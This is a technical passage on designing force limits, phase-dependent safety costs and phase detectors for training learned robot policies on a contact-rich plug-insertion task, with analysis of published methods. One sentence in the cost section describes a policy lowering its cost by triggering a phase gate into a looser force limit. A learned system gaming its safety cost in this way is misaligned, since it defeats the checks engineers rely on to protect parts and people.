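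### When the limit changes suddenly

A change of phase can cause a force spike. Suppose the plug is pressing against a stiff stop with 8 N when the seat phase begins, and the controller moves the reference 12 mm further in a single step to raise the push to 20 N. Without damping, the arm overshoots by as much as the step itself, so the force rises another 12 N past the target and peaks at 32 N.

Damping reduces the overshoot to a fraction e^(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)) of the step, where ζ is the damping ratio. Zhang and colleagues use a ratio of 0.7, which gives an overshoot of about 5%. But their formula sets the damping for the arm's own spring, and a stiff part acts as a second, much stiffer spring. For a 2 kg arm with a stiffness of 1,000 N per metre, a ratio of 0.7 requires damping of about 63 newton-seconds per metre. Against a stop with a stiffness of 10,000 N per metre, the same damping gives a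 ratio of 0.21 and an overshoot of 51%. The force then peaks at about 26 N, above the 25 N limit.

Moving the reference gradually reduces the overshoot. If the 12 mm movement takes 0.2 seconds, the overshoot is at most 1.6 N even without damping. A sudden change in stiffness also makes the force jump. Raising the stiffness from 400 to 600 N per metre with the reference in place immediately increases a 10 N push to 15 N. The controller can avoid this by pulling the reference back so that stiffness times distance stays constant.

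Lowering a limit causes a different problem. If the arm is pressing with 20 N when the limit drops to 5 N, a simple monitor will stop the robot for a push that was permitted a moment earlier. The loop in *Contact Harness* wouldn't stop the robot, but it only discards movement that adds load, so the reference would stay 20 mm ahead and the arm would keep pressing with 20 N. To reduce the force to 5 N, the controller has to pull the reference back by 15 mm, which takes 0.43 seconds at 35 mm per second.

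The phase table avoids this before the lift by requiring the downward push to end first. Recovery has no such condition, because it can begin while the robot is pushing hard on a jammed plug. The controller should therefore release the push before it starts to pull, and keep the 25 N seating limit in force during the release. If the push hasn't ended after about half a second, the robot should stop.

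## Turning the phase table into a training cost

A controller can block a forbidden push, but the policy will probably command it again. If the plug is pressing on the rim 3 mm from the opening, a 5 N cap protects the housing but leaves the plug where it is. Training can teach the policy to move sideways instead, but this requires a safety cost based on the phase table.

### From excess force to cost

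The simplest cost is the distance between the force and the current phase's band:

c = max(0, F − F_high, F_low − F)

F is the measured force, and F_low and F_high are the ends of the band. The cost is zero inside the band. If a phase has several bands, their costs add up, so a seating push of 27 N with a grip of 24 N gives a cost of 2 + 1 = 3 for that time step.

Only limits that prevent harm belong in this sum. The 1 N minimum push during search keeps the plug on the housing, but it should be left out because a weaker push only delays the task, and the reward can account for the delay. The lower grip limits belong because a weak grip can drop the unit. A drop should also add a separate fixed amount. If the attempt ends when the unit leaves the fingers, the grip formula adds 7 for a single step, which is far too little for a broken unit.

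Other formulas rank the same events very differently. Suppose the hand hits the housing with 40 N for two time steps during the approach, when the limit is 5 N. The housing cracks at 10 N, so the part is ruined. In another attempt, the arm seats the plug with 27 N for 50 steps, when the limit is 25 N. The base fails only at 50 N, so this does no harm.

| Charge | 40 N collision, 2 steps | 27 N seating push, 50 steps |
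|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: 1 per step over the limit | 2 | 50 |
| Excess force | 70 | 100 |
| Squared excess force | 2,450 | 200 |
| Highest excess only | 35 | 2 |

The yes-or-no penalty is the worst fit. It also stays the same when the policy reduces a collision from 40 N to 6 N, since both forces are over the limit.

Adding up the excess force at each step gives an impulse, which is force multiplied by time. At 20 steps per second, 70 newton-steps are 3.5 newton-seconds. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) lists bounds on force, its rate of change and impulse as separate parts of a practical definition of safety, along with limits specific to a region or phase. Impulse is a poor predictor of damage to a brittle rim, because whether the rim cracks depends on the peak force.

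Squaring the excess force gives the collision a much larger penalty, but a single simulated spike can then dominate the total. The highest force in the PAC-ACT tests was 8,452.5 N, from a probe driven into a rigid table. With a 60 N limit, the squared excess for that reading is about 70 million. A cap solves this, and it makes physical sense because once a housing has cracked, extra force does little more damage.

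Charging only for the peak takes a little more machinery, because constrained reinforcement learning adds up costs over time. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MDPO*, a training method for robot hands, keep a running record M of the highest cost so far in the attempt. Each step then costs only the amount by which it breaks the record:

charge = max(c − M, 0)

If the excess force is 10 N, then 35 N, then 20 N, the added costs are 10, 25 and 0, which sum to the peak of 35. The weakness is that after one hard knock, later knocks up to the same force add no cost. Zhou and colleagues therefore limit the total cost as well as the peak.

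The software also has to record the peak force within each policy step. In the earlier example of a 2 kg arm hitting the housing at 0.1 m per second, the force rises to 14 N and falls back to zero within 44 milliseconds. Its average over a 50-millisecond step is only about 8 N, so averaging would reduce the excess over a 5 N limit from 9 N to 3 N. A simulator computes forces at much shorter intervals than the policy acts, and the cost should use the highest force computed during each step.

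### Why the cost needs to know the phase

The record M has to be part of the state, which is the information that determines what happens next and the resulting cost. Without M, a 20 N excess would add 20 to the cost in one attempt and 0 in another, with no difference in the state to explain why.

The phase has to be included for the same reason. Suppose the plug is 4 mm deep and the arm pushes with 6 N. During insert, this is within the 8 N limit. If the plug has just jammed and the robot is in recovery, the arm should be pulling out, and the same push should be penalized. The position and force are identical, so the two cases can be distinguished only by their history.

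In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) track such history with a constraint automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one to another as symbols arrive. At each time step, their software translates what just happened into a symbol, advances the automaton and looks up the cost of the state it has reached. It also gives the automaton's state to the policy as an extra input.

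For the plug task, the automaton's states would be the twelve phases, and its symbols would be the events in the transition gates. For example, "tip 6 mm below first touch" moves the automaton from insert to seat. Quint and colleagues attach a fixed cost to each state, but a force cost needs to vary with the force as well as the phase. The automaton should therefore select the band, and the formula should then compute the excess.

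Both the cost and the policy need the phase. If the policy can't tell insertion from recovery, it learns a compromise that pushes too weakly during insertion and too hard during recovery. A policy that receives images and recent forces may be able to infer the phase, but supplying it directly makes learning easier.

Quint and colleagues tested the extra input in 12 simulated tasks in which a rolling robot had to avoid hazards. The automaton recorded how close the robot was to a hazard, in ten levels. Adding its state to the policy's input reduced the total cost over training in 11 of the 12 tasks, while reward rose in seven and fell in five. The policy already had distance readings, so the automaton gave it much the same information in a simpler form. A phase label adds information that the current readings may lack, and these experiments don't measure how much that helps.

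To give the policy a signal before a violation, they also added a shaping term that raises the cost when the automaton moves closer to a violation and removes that increase when it backs away. This could help with collisions, where excess force otherwise adds no cost until the hand has already hit something. In their tests, however, shaping improved the trade-off only when the penalty for violations was small.

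A policy can lower a phase-dependent cost without pressing less, by triggering the gate into a phase with a looser limit. During training in simulation, the gates should therefore use the true positions of the parts, so that the 25 N limit applies only when the plug is 6 mm into the opening.

### The multiplier that enforces a budget

The adjustable weight that constrained training puts on the cost is a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The software updates it after each batch of attempts:

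λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

C is the average cost per attempt in the batch, d is the budget and η sets the size of the update. λ rises while C exceeds d, which penalizes violations more heavily, and falls once C drops below d.

Suppose completing the plug task earns a reward of 100, the budget is 10 newton-steps, η is 0.01 and every attempt includes the 70 newton-step collision. Each update then raises λ by 0.6. After three updates λ is 1.8 and the collision penalty is 126, which exceeds the reward for completing the task. If the policy then learns to avoid the housing and its average cost drops to 4, λ falls by only 0.06 per update and takes 30 updates to return to zero. The policy may be overcautious for much of that time. When λ gets low enough, collisions can again be worth the penalty, and the cycle repeats. *ShieldVLA* lists such oscillation among the method's known weaknesses.

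A budget of zero doesn't work well either. The average cost can't be negative, so λ could never fall. Any unavoidable cost would raise λ indefinitely, and the policy would eventually do best by not moving.

### One budget or several

With a single budget for all phases, a policy can offset harm in one phase by lowering its total in another. Suppose a policy makes both mistakes from the table in every attempt. The collision adds 70 newton-steps and the long seating push adds 100, for a total of 170. If the budget is 80, the policy can meet it by fixing the harmless push and keeping the collision that cracks the housing. Fixing only the collision would leave the total at 100, still over budget.

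Separate budgets prevent this trade. The engineer could allow 1 newton-step for the approach and 100 for seating, each with its own multiplier. The seating push would then be within its budget, but the collision would exceed the approach budget seventyfold, and the approach multiplier would keep rising until the policy stopped hitting the housing.

The twelve phases probably shouldn't each have their own budget. Zhou and colleagues warn that additional multipliers can make training unstable or too conservative, and rare phases provide little data. If one attempt in ten enters recovery and each recovery has a cost of 50, the average over all attempts is only 5, which makes violent recoveries look mild. The recovery budget should therefore apply to each visit. Three budgets would probably be enough for the other phases: one for phases where contact is forbidden, one for phases where the robot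 presses on the housing or tray, and one for grip force.

Discounting can also favour some phases over others. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision at step 200, ten seconds into the attempt, counts only 13% as much as the same collision at the start. Training would then protect the approach well but barely protect transport. Costs should have little or no discount, even if the reward is still discounted.

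Dividing the excess by the limit is a simpler way to make phases comparable. The collision then has a cost of 2 × 35/5 = 14 and the seating push has a cost of 50 × 2/25 = 4, so even a shared budget ranks them correctly. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (CG-RL) measures the excess from 90% of the limit and squares the ratio, which gives about 101 for the collision and 1.6 for the push.

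This works for the rim and the base because both limits are half the force that does damage, so an excess equal to the limit means a broken part in either phase. But the grip force limit is 30 N and the plug dents at 40 N, so an excess of a third of the limit already does damage. The engineer can correct for this by dividing the excess by the gap between the limit and the damaging force, which is 5 N for the rim, 25 N for the base and 10 N for the grip. A cost of 1 then means damage in every case, and the division still works where the permitted force is zero.

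### What SafeVLA's budget measures

The best-known constrained training of a VLA, *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), doesn't use force. It trains a simulated household robot to find, pick up and fetch objects, and adds a cost of 1 for each violation. Violations include colliding repeatedly in a narrow corner, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down something precariously placed and touching a hot stove.

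They compared the result with FLaRe, a method that trains only for task success:

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per attempt, FLaRe | Cost per attempt, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, the cost fell by 84% with no loss of success, partly because of the adaptive multiplier. Zhang and colleagues also tried fixed penalties, but none that met the same cost limit reached the same success rate.

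The budget was 20% of the cost FLaRe incurred. Setting a relative budget is a common way to avoid choosing an absolute number, but it makes the definition of safe depend on how rough the comparison policy is. In the plug task, a fifth of a careless policy's collisions could still crack many housings.

SafeVLA's limits depend on the type of violation and stay the same in every phase. Because each violation counts as 1, a light brush against a vase can add the same cost as a blow that shatters it. The method could take force costs without any change to the multiplier, but its results don't show how well a VLA would learn from them. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA on safety costs that a video model predicts. These costs are even further removed from force, because a finger pressing on a rigid wall with 2 N looks much the same on video as one pressing with 20 N.

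### Averages and rare accidents

Because a budget limits only the average cost, even the strict approach budget of 1 newton-step allows the 70 newton-step collision in one attempt out of 70. At that rate, a line that assembles 1,000 units a day would crack about 14 housings a day and still stay within its budget. Many contact failures are irreversible, as *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out, so 69 gentle attempts don't make up for one cracked housing.

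The peak-based cost in *MDPO* doesn't solve this, because the method still limits only the average of the peaks across attempts. A budget of 5 N would allow a peak excess of 35 N in one attempt out of seven if the other six had no excess.

Several alternatives limit bad attempts directly. Quint and colleagues mention one by Chow and others (2017), which limits the average cost of the worst few percent of attempts. If the worst 1% all contain the collision, their average is 70, however low the cost of the other 99%. Another option is to assign a cost of 1 to each attempt that breaks a part and set the budget at 0.001. It then takes about 3,000 attempts without a breakage to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand.

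*ShieldVLA* measures safety by the worst moment instead of the sum of costs. It trains a separate network to estimate the smallest safety margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If that estimate is comfortably positive, the policy trains on the reward alone, and otherwise it trains only on getting back to safety. Across five navigation and manipulation tests, this reduced the total cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

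For the plug task, the margin could be 5 N minus the contact force during the approach and 25 N minus the pushing force during seating. *ShieldVLA* instead gets its margins from a vision-language model that rates camera images for things like the distance to the nearest obstacle, and it has no limits that change by phase. The estimate is also learned and can be wrong, so the speed limit near the housing has to stay in the controller.

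### FORGE and the force limit as an input

Most training with actual force limits puts the penalty straight into the reward, with a fixed weight and no budget. In FORGE, Noseworthy and colleagues subtract

β · max(0, |F| − F_limit)

where β is the weight. This is the excess-force cost from above without a lower limit. Their policy also receives F_limit as an input, and training varies it, so that a user can change the limit later without retraining.

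FORGE trained its policies in simulation and tested them on a real arm, with 45 trials for each method and part. With an 8 mm peg, FORGE succeeded in 84% of trials, and its peak force averaged 12.8 N. A version trained without the penalty succeeded in 71%, with an average peak of 16.6 N. With a softer controller, that version's average peak force fell to 11.9 N, but its success rate also fell, to 64%. Softening the controller therefore did not reproduce the effect of the penalty, which lowered peak force and raised the success rate.

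Forces can exceed the limit. In a further peg test with a 7.5 N limit, Noseworthy and colleagues judged compliance by the mean force over a trial, which can stay under the limit while individual peaks exceed it.

FORGE can also search for the right limit. The robot starts at 7.5 N and adds 5 N after each failed attempt, until the policy predicts that it has succeeded. In ten runs with the snap-fit buckle, which needs 15 N, the buckle went in every time, nine times on the third attempt, at 17.5 N. In two of the ten runs, the policy failed to detect that the buckle was in.

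This search would be risky for the plug because it raises the force limit after a failed attempt, even though the plug may have been beside the opening. The second attempt would then press on the rim with up to 12.5 N, enough to crack it. The search should apply only to the seating limit, after the robot has confirmed that the plug is inside. FORGE does not make this distinction, because it uses a single limit for all phases.

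### Later work on force penalties

CG-RL also gives the policy its force limit as an input, in a simulated task of inserting a peg into a slanted hole. The policy completed 85.8% of insertions without exceeding the limit, compared with 50.1% for a controller with a fixed stiffness setting. A version without the limit as an input did almost as well overall, at 82.4%. The gap was much larger at 6.5 N, the strictest limit in the training range, where the policy succeeded in 36.9% of attempts with the limit as an input and 3.1% without it.

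With a force limit of 5.5 N, below the training range, the informed policy completed most insertions but exceeded the limit in every one it completed. A reward penalty discourages excess force, but a policy may still exceed the limit when completing the task adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. The insertion motion in CG-RL has five phases, from alignment to final insertion, but the force limit stays the same throughout each attempt.

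*Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Nguyen, Kim and Lee, 2026) places a learned reflex between the robot's commands and its joints. The reflex has no force sensor and infers contact from the last half-second of joint movement. Its training penalizes excess force as FORGE does. In one test, a two-armed robot lifted a box while its commands placed the hands as much as 17.5 cm inside the box. In simulation, the force on each palm stayed at or below the 2 N limit. With a real peg and a clearance of 0.02 mm, the reflex raised the success rate from at most 22% to between 36% and 58% and cut the average contact force by more than half.

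The reflex has a switch that comes close to a phase label. When it is on, the policy yields to contact and is penalized for excess force; when it is off, the policy follows its commands exactly and the force penalties don't apply. The force limit never changes. In the plug task, the switch would turn the penalties off during the approach, when the hand moves freely and an accidental knock should be penalized most. The penalty also uses the average force over each policy step, which understates the peak force of short impacts.

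PAC-ACT, by Pang and colleagues, adds a force penalty when it retrains a policy first trained on 800 demonstrations. In the simulated task, a probe follows the inner edge of a rubber ring, and the penalty applies to forces above 60 N throughout the task. The median peak force fell from 105.4 N to 20.74 N, and the highest fell from 8,452.5 N to 120.9 N. The share of force readings above 60 N fell from 4.6% to 0.1%, and the success rate rose from 60% to 100%.

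Some of these figures conflict. If the median peak before retraining was 105.4 N, at least half of the attempts would have exceeded 60 N, but the same comparison gives 20%. The drop in the share of readings is probably more reliable. The retraining also rewarded touching the right places, smooth motion and speed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the force penalty. A probe that stays on course has fewer collisions regardless of the force penalty. After retraining, 6% of attempts still exceeded 60 N, so a low median doesn't rule out high peaks.

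In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to take small objects from a person's hand, with a force limit of 50 N. Without a force term in the reward, 52% of attempts exceeded the limit. Adding one reduced this to 13%, and further terms for smooth motion and a slower final approach reduced it to 0.2%. The trained policy succeeded in about 87% of attempts, compared with 33% for Constrained Policy Optimization and 56% for a Lagrangian constrained method. Mulkana and colleagues chose their reward weights by comparing five combinations, and may not have tuned the two constrained methods in the same way.

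Their formula penalizes each extra newton equally below and above the 50 N limit, because its bonus for gentle contact and its penalty for hard contact both simplify to the limit minus the force. The limit only sets the size of the bonus for touching the hand. That suits a handover, where less force is always better. During seating, the formula would penalize every newton of the 20 N push needed to seat the plug, and raising the limit for that phase would not reduce the penalty per newton.

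A policy for the plug task could combine the constraint automaton with the input from FORGE. At every time step, the automaton would select the current band, and the policy would receive that band's limits with the camera images and force readings. The limits would have to change within training attempts, because a policy trained only with constant limits has never had to reduce a 20 N push to 5 N when the phase changed.

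## Detecting which phase a learned policy is in

The safety cost and the controller can apply the right force band only if they receive the current phase. A hand-written program can supply it, but a learned policy usually outputs only movements. *FR-VLA*, for example, outputs eight hand poses at a time, each with a gripper command. A command to move 10 mm down could belong to search, insertion or an approach about to end on the rim.

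Engineers usually build a phase detector in two stages. First, a script labels recorded attempts offline, where it can use later events to label earlier ones. Then a neural network learns to predict those labels from signals available while the robot moves. The network also learns any systematic errors in the script's labels.

### Where the label can come from

| Source | What it can distinguish | Main weakness |
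|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Which surfaces touch and how deep the plug is | Unavailable on a real robot |
| Gripper and force signals | Whether something touches, and how hard | The same force occurs in several phases |
| Camera images and the instruction | How far the task has progressed | Poor at millimetre distances |
| The policy's internal state or choices | What the policy is attempting | The attempt may be in the wrong place |

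Simulator state gives the most exact phase labels. Brown and colleagues used it to divide simulated peg insertions into approach, contact and insertion. Contact began at the first touch, and insertion began when the peg was first centred and partly inside the hole. On average, approach took roughly 20% of an attempt, contact 30% and insertion 50%. A network can learn to predict such labels from forces and images, which a real robot also has, though simulated forces and images never match real ones exactly.

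Force readings change within milliseconds of a touch, but the same reading can occur in different phases. In the plug task, 3 N could mean that the plug is pressing on the housing during search or that the tray is carrying the finished unit. A camera easily tells those two cases apart, but it does much worse inside the opening. *PhaForce* points out that a fully seated plug and one jammed on the rim can look identical there at millimetre scale.

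A detector that relies only on the policy's behaviour can output the wrong phase when the policy makes an error. If the policy's estimate of the housing's position is off by 10 mm, the policy may push as if it were inserting the plug while the tip is still on the rim. The detector would then output "insert".

### Labelling a recording from its forces

FR-VLA's labels come from a script that reads the force at the wrist ten times per second, without subtracting the payload. It works as follows:

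1. Split the recording wherever the gripper goes from closed to open.
2. Take the median of the last ten contact-free readings as a reference, and compute how far each new reading is from it.
3. Start a contact event when the difference is at least 5 N for three readings in a row (0.3 seconds). End it when the difference is below 2.5 N for five readings in a row (0.5 seconds).
4. Keep only the major events, with a peak of at least 8 N that is also at least half the largest peak in that part of the recording.
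5. Apply the label "contact" from the start of the first major event to the last reading that differs by 2.5 N or more from the reference before that event.
6. Label the remaining readings "free". In the two tasks with a long approach, label the last second before contact "approach".

The gap between 5 N and 2.5 N stops the label from flickering. If the force hardly varies for 1.5 seconds, the script adds that stretch to the reference, so the constant tension of a cable or seat belt stops counting as contact. A steady push would also stop counting, but step 5 uses the older reference, so the contact label continues.

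This script would mislabel the plug task. Suppose the plug presses on the housing with 3 N during search, slides in with 4 N and needs 20 N to seat. The first two forces stay below 5 N, so the script would label search and insertion as free motion, except for the last second before the seating push, which it would label as approach. The contact label would start only with the seating push.

The contact label would also end much too late, because the gripper stays closed from grasp to release and the script treats everything in between as one stretch. If the arm presses the unit onto the tray with 2 N more than the unit's weight, the reading differs from the early reference by 3 N, and the contact label runs from seating through lift and transport to the tray. The script suits FR-VLA's own tasks, which have one main contact between gripper openings. For the plug task, an engineer would need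 lower thresholds, a quieter sensor and a separate rule that ends the contact label when the unit leaves the fixture.

Steps 4 and 5 need the complete recording, so the script can't run on a moving robot. Step 3 could, but it would be too slow to protect the housing. If the commanded position advances at 20 mm per second and the arm's stiffness is 1,000 N per metre, a 0.3-second wait adds 6 N. The force would rise from 5 N to 11 N before the detector registered contact, exceeding the 10 N at which the rim cracks.

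### Labels without a force sensor

Many cheap arms have no force sensor, so *FACTR 2* (2026) estimates the external torque at each joint from the motor currents. A network trained on ten minutes of contact-free motion predicts the torque needed for the movement itself. The software subtracts this prediction from the torque the motors produce, and the remainder should come from contact.

The labelling rule sums the absolute torques across all joints. The contact label switches on when the sum reaches an upper threshold and off when it falls to a lower one. Between the thresholds, the label keeps its previous value. The rule labels the last second before each contact period "pre-contact" and everything else free motion. Unlike FR-VLA's script, it doesn't merge separate touches, so a plug that bounces twice on the housing produces two contact periods.

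The weakest touch the rule can detect depends on the error in the torque estimate. On a Franka arm moving freely, the average error was 0.41 newton-metres per joint, slightly lower than that of the arm's own torque sensors. Over seven joints, that adds up to about 2.9 newton-metres even when nothing touches the arm. A 5 N push acting half a metre from three of the joints adds about 7.5 newton-metres, which is easy to detect, but a 1 N search push at the same distance adds only 1.5. On a $2,500 arm, the error was only 0.018 newton-metres per joint, but it could be checked only in free motion because that arm has no sensor to compare with.

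Held objects also cause errors. If the gripper was empty during the ten minutes of training motion, the weight of the finished unit would look like 3 N of contact throughout transport.

FACTR 2 uses its labels to choose training examples. Drawing more examples from the last second before contact gave an average task progress of 82% over five tasks, compared with 67% when the extra examples came only from contact itself. A few wrong labels do little harm in this use, because they only change how often an example appears in training. When labels set a force limit, a single wrong one can allow a push that breaks the part.

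### Segmenting a single demonstration

Li and Brock (2026), in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, use a script to divide one human demonstration into phases and then have the robot check the result. The script cuts the recording where the gripper opens or closes. It then smooths the force signal with a method that removes noise but keeps sharp edges, and cuts again wherever the force crosses 10 N. Segments with an average force below 2 N count as free motion, and the rest count as contact.

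A contact piece may contain several kinds of movement, such as sliding along a surface and then dropping into a slot. The script therefore also splits pieces where the hand's velocity passes through zero, since people tend to pause or reverse direction between movements. It then discards pieces in which the hand moves less than 2 cm.

That last step would remove the whole insertion in the plug task, because the opening is only 10 mm deep. The 10 N threshold would also miss the search phase. Both numbers suit larger movements and firmer contacts, such as turning keys and opening drawers. An engineer would have to reduce them for a small connector.

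A smooth demonstration often contains too little contact to show what is constraining the object. A straight slide, for instance, could follow a groove or cross an open surface. Li and Brock's robot replays the demonstration and pushes sideways halfway through each contact segment. If something blocks the push, the object is in a groove, and if the object moves freely, it is on an open surface. The sideways nudge at the start of the insert phase in the plug task works the same way.

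The robot also tests each boundary by starting the next phase's movement early. If something blocks the movement, a contact breaks at that boundary, as when a plug slides off the housing's surface into the opening. Otherwise, a new contact forms there.

During execution, the robot moves in ways that make phase boundaries easier to detect. If the hand stopped just above a surface, the software could mistake the missing contact for the end of the sliding phase and move on too soon, so the robot keeps moving until it touches. Before a contact is due to break, the robot presses gently in the direction that will open up, which turns a faint change in force into a clear movement. The policies succeeded in over 90% of attempts across seven real tasks, but they are built from explicit phases, so their phases are already labeled. A VLA would need a separate detector to get the same benefit.

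### Learning the boundaries and the limits together

In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recover phase boundaries and limits in a single calculation, whereas labelling scripts find only the boundaries, and the limits have to be set later. They track points on the objects in a video and assume that the demonstrator moves the objects as little as possible while staying within unknown limits, so a detour is evidence of a limit. If a person carries a cup around an obstacle, for example, the estimated clearance is the smallest distance between the cup and the obstacle.

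Write the amount of movement as J and the limit as g ≤ 0. Leaving out the terms for how the objects can move, the best path within the limit satisfies

∇J + λ∇g = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and λg = 0

The multiplier λ measures how strongly the limit pushes the path away from the one with the least movement. The last condition allows λ to be positive only where the path lies exactly on the limit. The solver searches for the limits and stage boundaries that come closest to satisfying these equations, with each limit applying only in its own stage.

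In a simulated knot-tying task, the solver placed the two boundaries at steps 18 and 48, close to the true ones. It also inferred that one end of the rope had to stay within 42 mm of the loop's centre in the second stage and within 111 mm of its final position in the third. A real robot arm then poured from a cup and placed a hammer on a shelf, five times each, and every attempt stayed within the learned limits.

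The evidence for the number and order of stages is weaker. The researchers supplied three possible sequences for the knot. The correct one fitted best, but the next best had an error less than 1% larger.

All the learned limits are distances and angles, and force limits would be harder to learn this way. The equations can locate a limit only if the demonstration reaches it. Demonstrators don't seat a plug with the greatest force the base can withstand, so a 20 N demonstration does not show that the base fails at 50 N. The method might still find where the required force changes, and so give the boundary between the insert and seat phases. The upper limits would have to come from breakage tests.

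### Predicting the phase a fraction of a second ahead

PhaForce has the most detailed online detector among these systems. A small network runs 24 times per second and takes about 3 milliseconds per run. Its inputs are three camera views, the arm's pose and the last 1.5 seconds of force and torque. It outputs the probability of contact and a probability for each phase, such as 70% search and 30% insert. A script generates the training labels from the force, torque and tool pose.

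The network trains on labels from slightly later in the recording than its inputs, so it learns to predict whether contact will occur within the next eight steps (a third of a second) and which phase the robot will be in three steps from now (an eighth of a second). This early warning is useful because the part of the policy that plans movements takes about 120 milliseconds per plan.

The position of a contact is easier to predict than its force. *An Adaptive Framework for Reliable Trajectory Following in Changing-Contact Robot Manipulation Tasks* (2021) explains that impact force depends on the robot's speed and stiffness, while the position and direction of contact stay much the same when the robot repeats a task. Its robot estimates the contact position and refines the estimate after each contact. If the housing is in a new place every time, a policy would need to measure the contact position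 relative to the housing.

An early label is suitable for permission to touch, which has to start before contact, but less suitable for raising a force limit. A plug descending at 20 mm per second moves 2.5 mm in an eighth of a second, and the boundary between search and insert is only 2 mm deep. The label could therefore change to "insert" while the tip is still on the rim.

PhaForce uses the phase probabilities to blend its fast corrections. With 70% search and 30% insert, it applies 70% of the sideways correction and 30% of the correction along the plug's axis, and scales both by the probability of contact. Blending works for small corrections because a partly wrong one does little damage. Force limits shouldn't be blended, because with 70% search at 5 N and 30% seat at 25 N, the weighted average is 11 N, which is enough to crack the rim. The controller should use the lowest limit among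 the phases that are reasonably likely.

To test how much the phase information matters, the researchers replaced the phase probabilities with equal values in both training and use. The success rate fell from 85% to 25% for plugging in a USB connector (from 17 to 5 of 20 attempts), and from 85% to 45% for wiping a board 3 cm higher than in the demonstrations. The contact probability was still available in both tests, so contact alone was a poor substitute for the phase.

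This experiment measures how much the policy relies on the phase probabilities. PhaForce doesn't report how often the detector's most likely phase is correct, so an engineer who wanted to use the detector to switch force limits would have to measure that.

### Inferring contact from images and the instruction

In FR-VLA, the phase detector is part of the policy. The policy's vision-language model has a few extra learned inputs, called force query tokens, which draw on the camera images and the instruction. A small output layer turns them into phase probabilities. This part of the model does not receive the measured force. It is trained with labels from the force script to predict the phase from the camera images.

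The probabilities then control how much attention the policy pays to a separate record of recent forces. The adjustment shrinks when the prediction is uncertain, through the factor

1 − H(p) / log K

H(p) is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and K is the number of phases. With two phases, a 99% prediction gives a factor of 0.92, a 90% prediction gives 0.53 and an even split gives zero. When the factor is zero, the policy returns to its usual level of attention to force. A detector for force limits could use the same factor to switch to the stricter limit when the prediction is uncertain.

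FR-VLA reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of contact frames that the model labels correctly and the share of free frames that it labels correctly. A detector that always output "free" would score 50%.

| Task | Balanced accuracy | Share of training frames with contact |
|---|---|---|
| Gear assembly | 93.7% | 36% |
| Connecting cables to a switch | 90.5% | 47% |
| Seat belt buckle | 88.5% | 37% |
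| Screw tightening | 86.2% | 44% |
| Cleaning a curved surface | 80.6% | 56% |

These figures measure only how well the model distinguishes contact from no contact. In the two tasks where the model also predicts an approach phase, the evaluation merges that phase with free motion. The figures don't show how well the model would separate five phases, let alone the twelve in the plug task, where several of the important boundaries are between two kinds of contact.

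The reference labels are also imperfect, because the researchers produced them by running the force script on recordings of the policy's own attempts. If the script mislabels a gentle search as free motion and the model makes the same mistake, the model's answer counts as correct. The model and the script disagree mostly near the start and end of contact, where the images change only gradually. A camera is unlikely to resolve the last millimetre before the plug touches the housing.

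A single contact label covers everything between the first firm touch and the final release. In one attempt, an Ethernet plug jammed twice and the policy pulled it back each time. The force dropped almost to zero, but the predicted phase stayed "contact". This helps the policy keep using force readings while it recovers. Setting force limits would require telling seating from recovery, because the plug task allows a 25 N push during seating but only a 4 N pull during recovery.

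Recent force readings do contain some of that detail. FR-VLA sorts each 0.8-second stretch of force and torque into one of eight patterns, which it learns without phase labels. In screw tightening, one pattern was 3.3 times more likely than average to coincide with jamming, and another was 5 times more likely to coincide with pulling back. The links were weaker in gear assembly. A detector could use both together, identifying the stage of the task from images and what is happening within a contact from force patterns.

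The inferred phase seems to improve the policy. Removing phase-based control of attention reduced average success over six test stages from 58% to 35%. On gear assembly, FR-VLA succeeded in 90% of attempts, while a version whose attention to force depended on the force's magnitude succeeded in 70%. Each version made 20 attempts, so this gap could be partly luck.

### Reading the phase from the policy's choices

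The phase can be inferred from some policies' actions. Brown and colleagues used a method called MATCH to train policies that switch between force and position control. These policies chose force control in 84% of the steps with contact and 2.9% of those without. Used as a contact detector, this choice would have a balanced accuracy of about 91%, similar to FR-VLA's scores, though the tasks differ and the simulator's contact labels are exact. If contact occurs in 30% of steps, about 93% of the steps under force control would involve contact.

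The choice between force and position control also varies with the phase within contact. The policies almost never used force control during the approach. After the first touch, they often used it along the peg's axis while mostly keeping position control sideways, which presses the peg against the surface as it slides towards the hole. They used force control along the axis less often once the peg was in. An outside monitor could therefore recognise approach, search and insertion from the pattern of choices, at least on average over many attempts.

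The policies developed this pattern only when trained with the term based on the simulator's contact state. Without it, the probability of choosing force control stayed below 0.1%. The result shows that a policy can learn to signal contact through its actions when training includes contact labels. It gives no reason to expect the same signal from an ordinary VLA, which doesn't make an observable choice between control modes.

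The positions an ordinary VLA commands give weaker evidence of its phase. A command 20 mm past the point where the plug stopped suggests that the policy is seating the plug, but a policy that has misjudged the housing's position also commands points inside the wall. The monitor would need force and depth readings to distinguish the two cases.

### Separating intended from accidental contact

Sometimes the controller only needs to know whether a contact is part of the task. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from detecting a contact, locating it on the arm and identifying what the arm touched. Classifiers for this problem come mostly from work on robots that share a space with people, who may take hold of the arm to guide it or bump into it.

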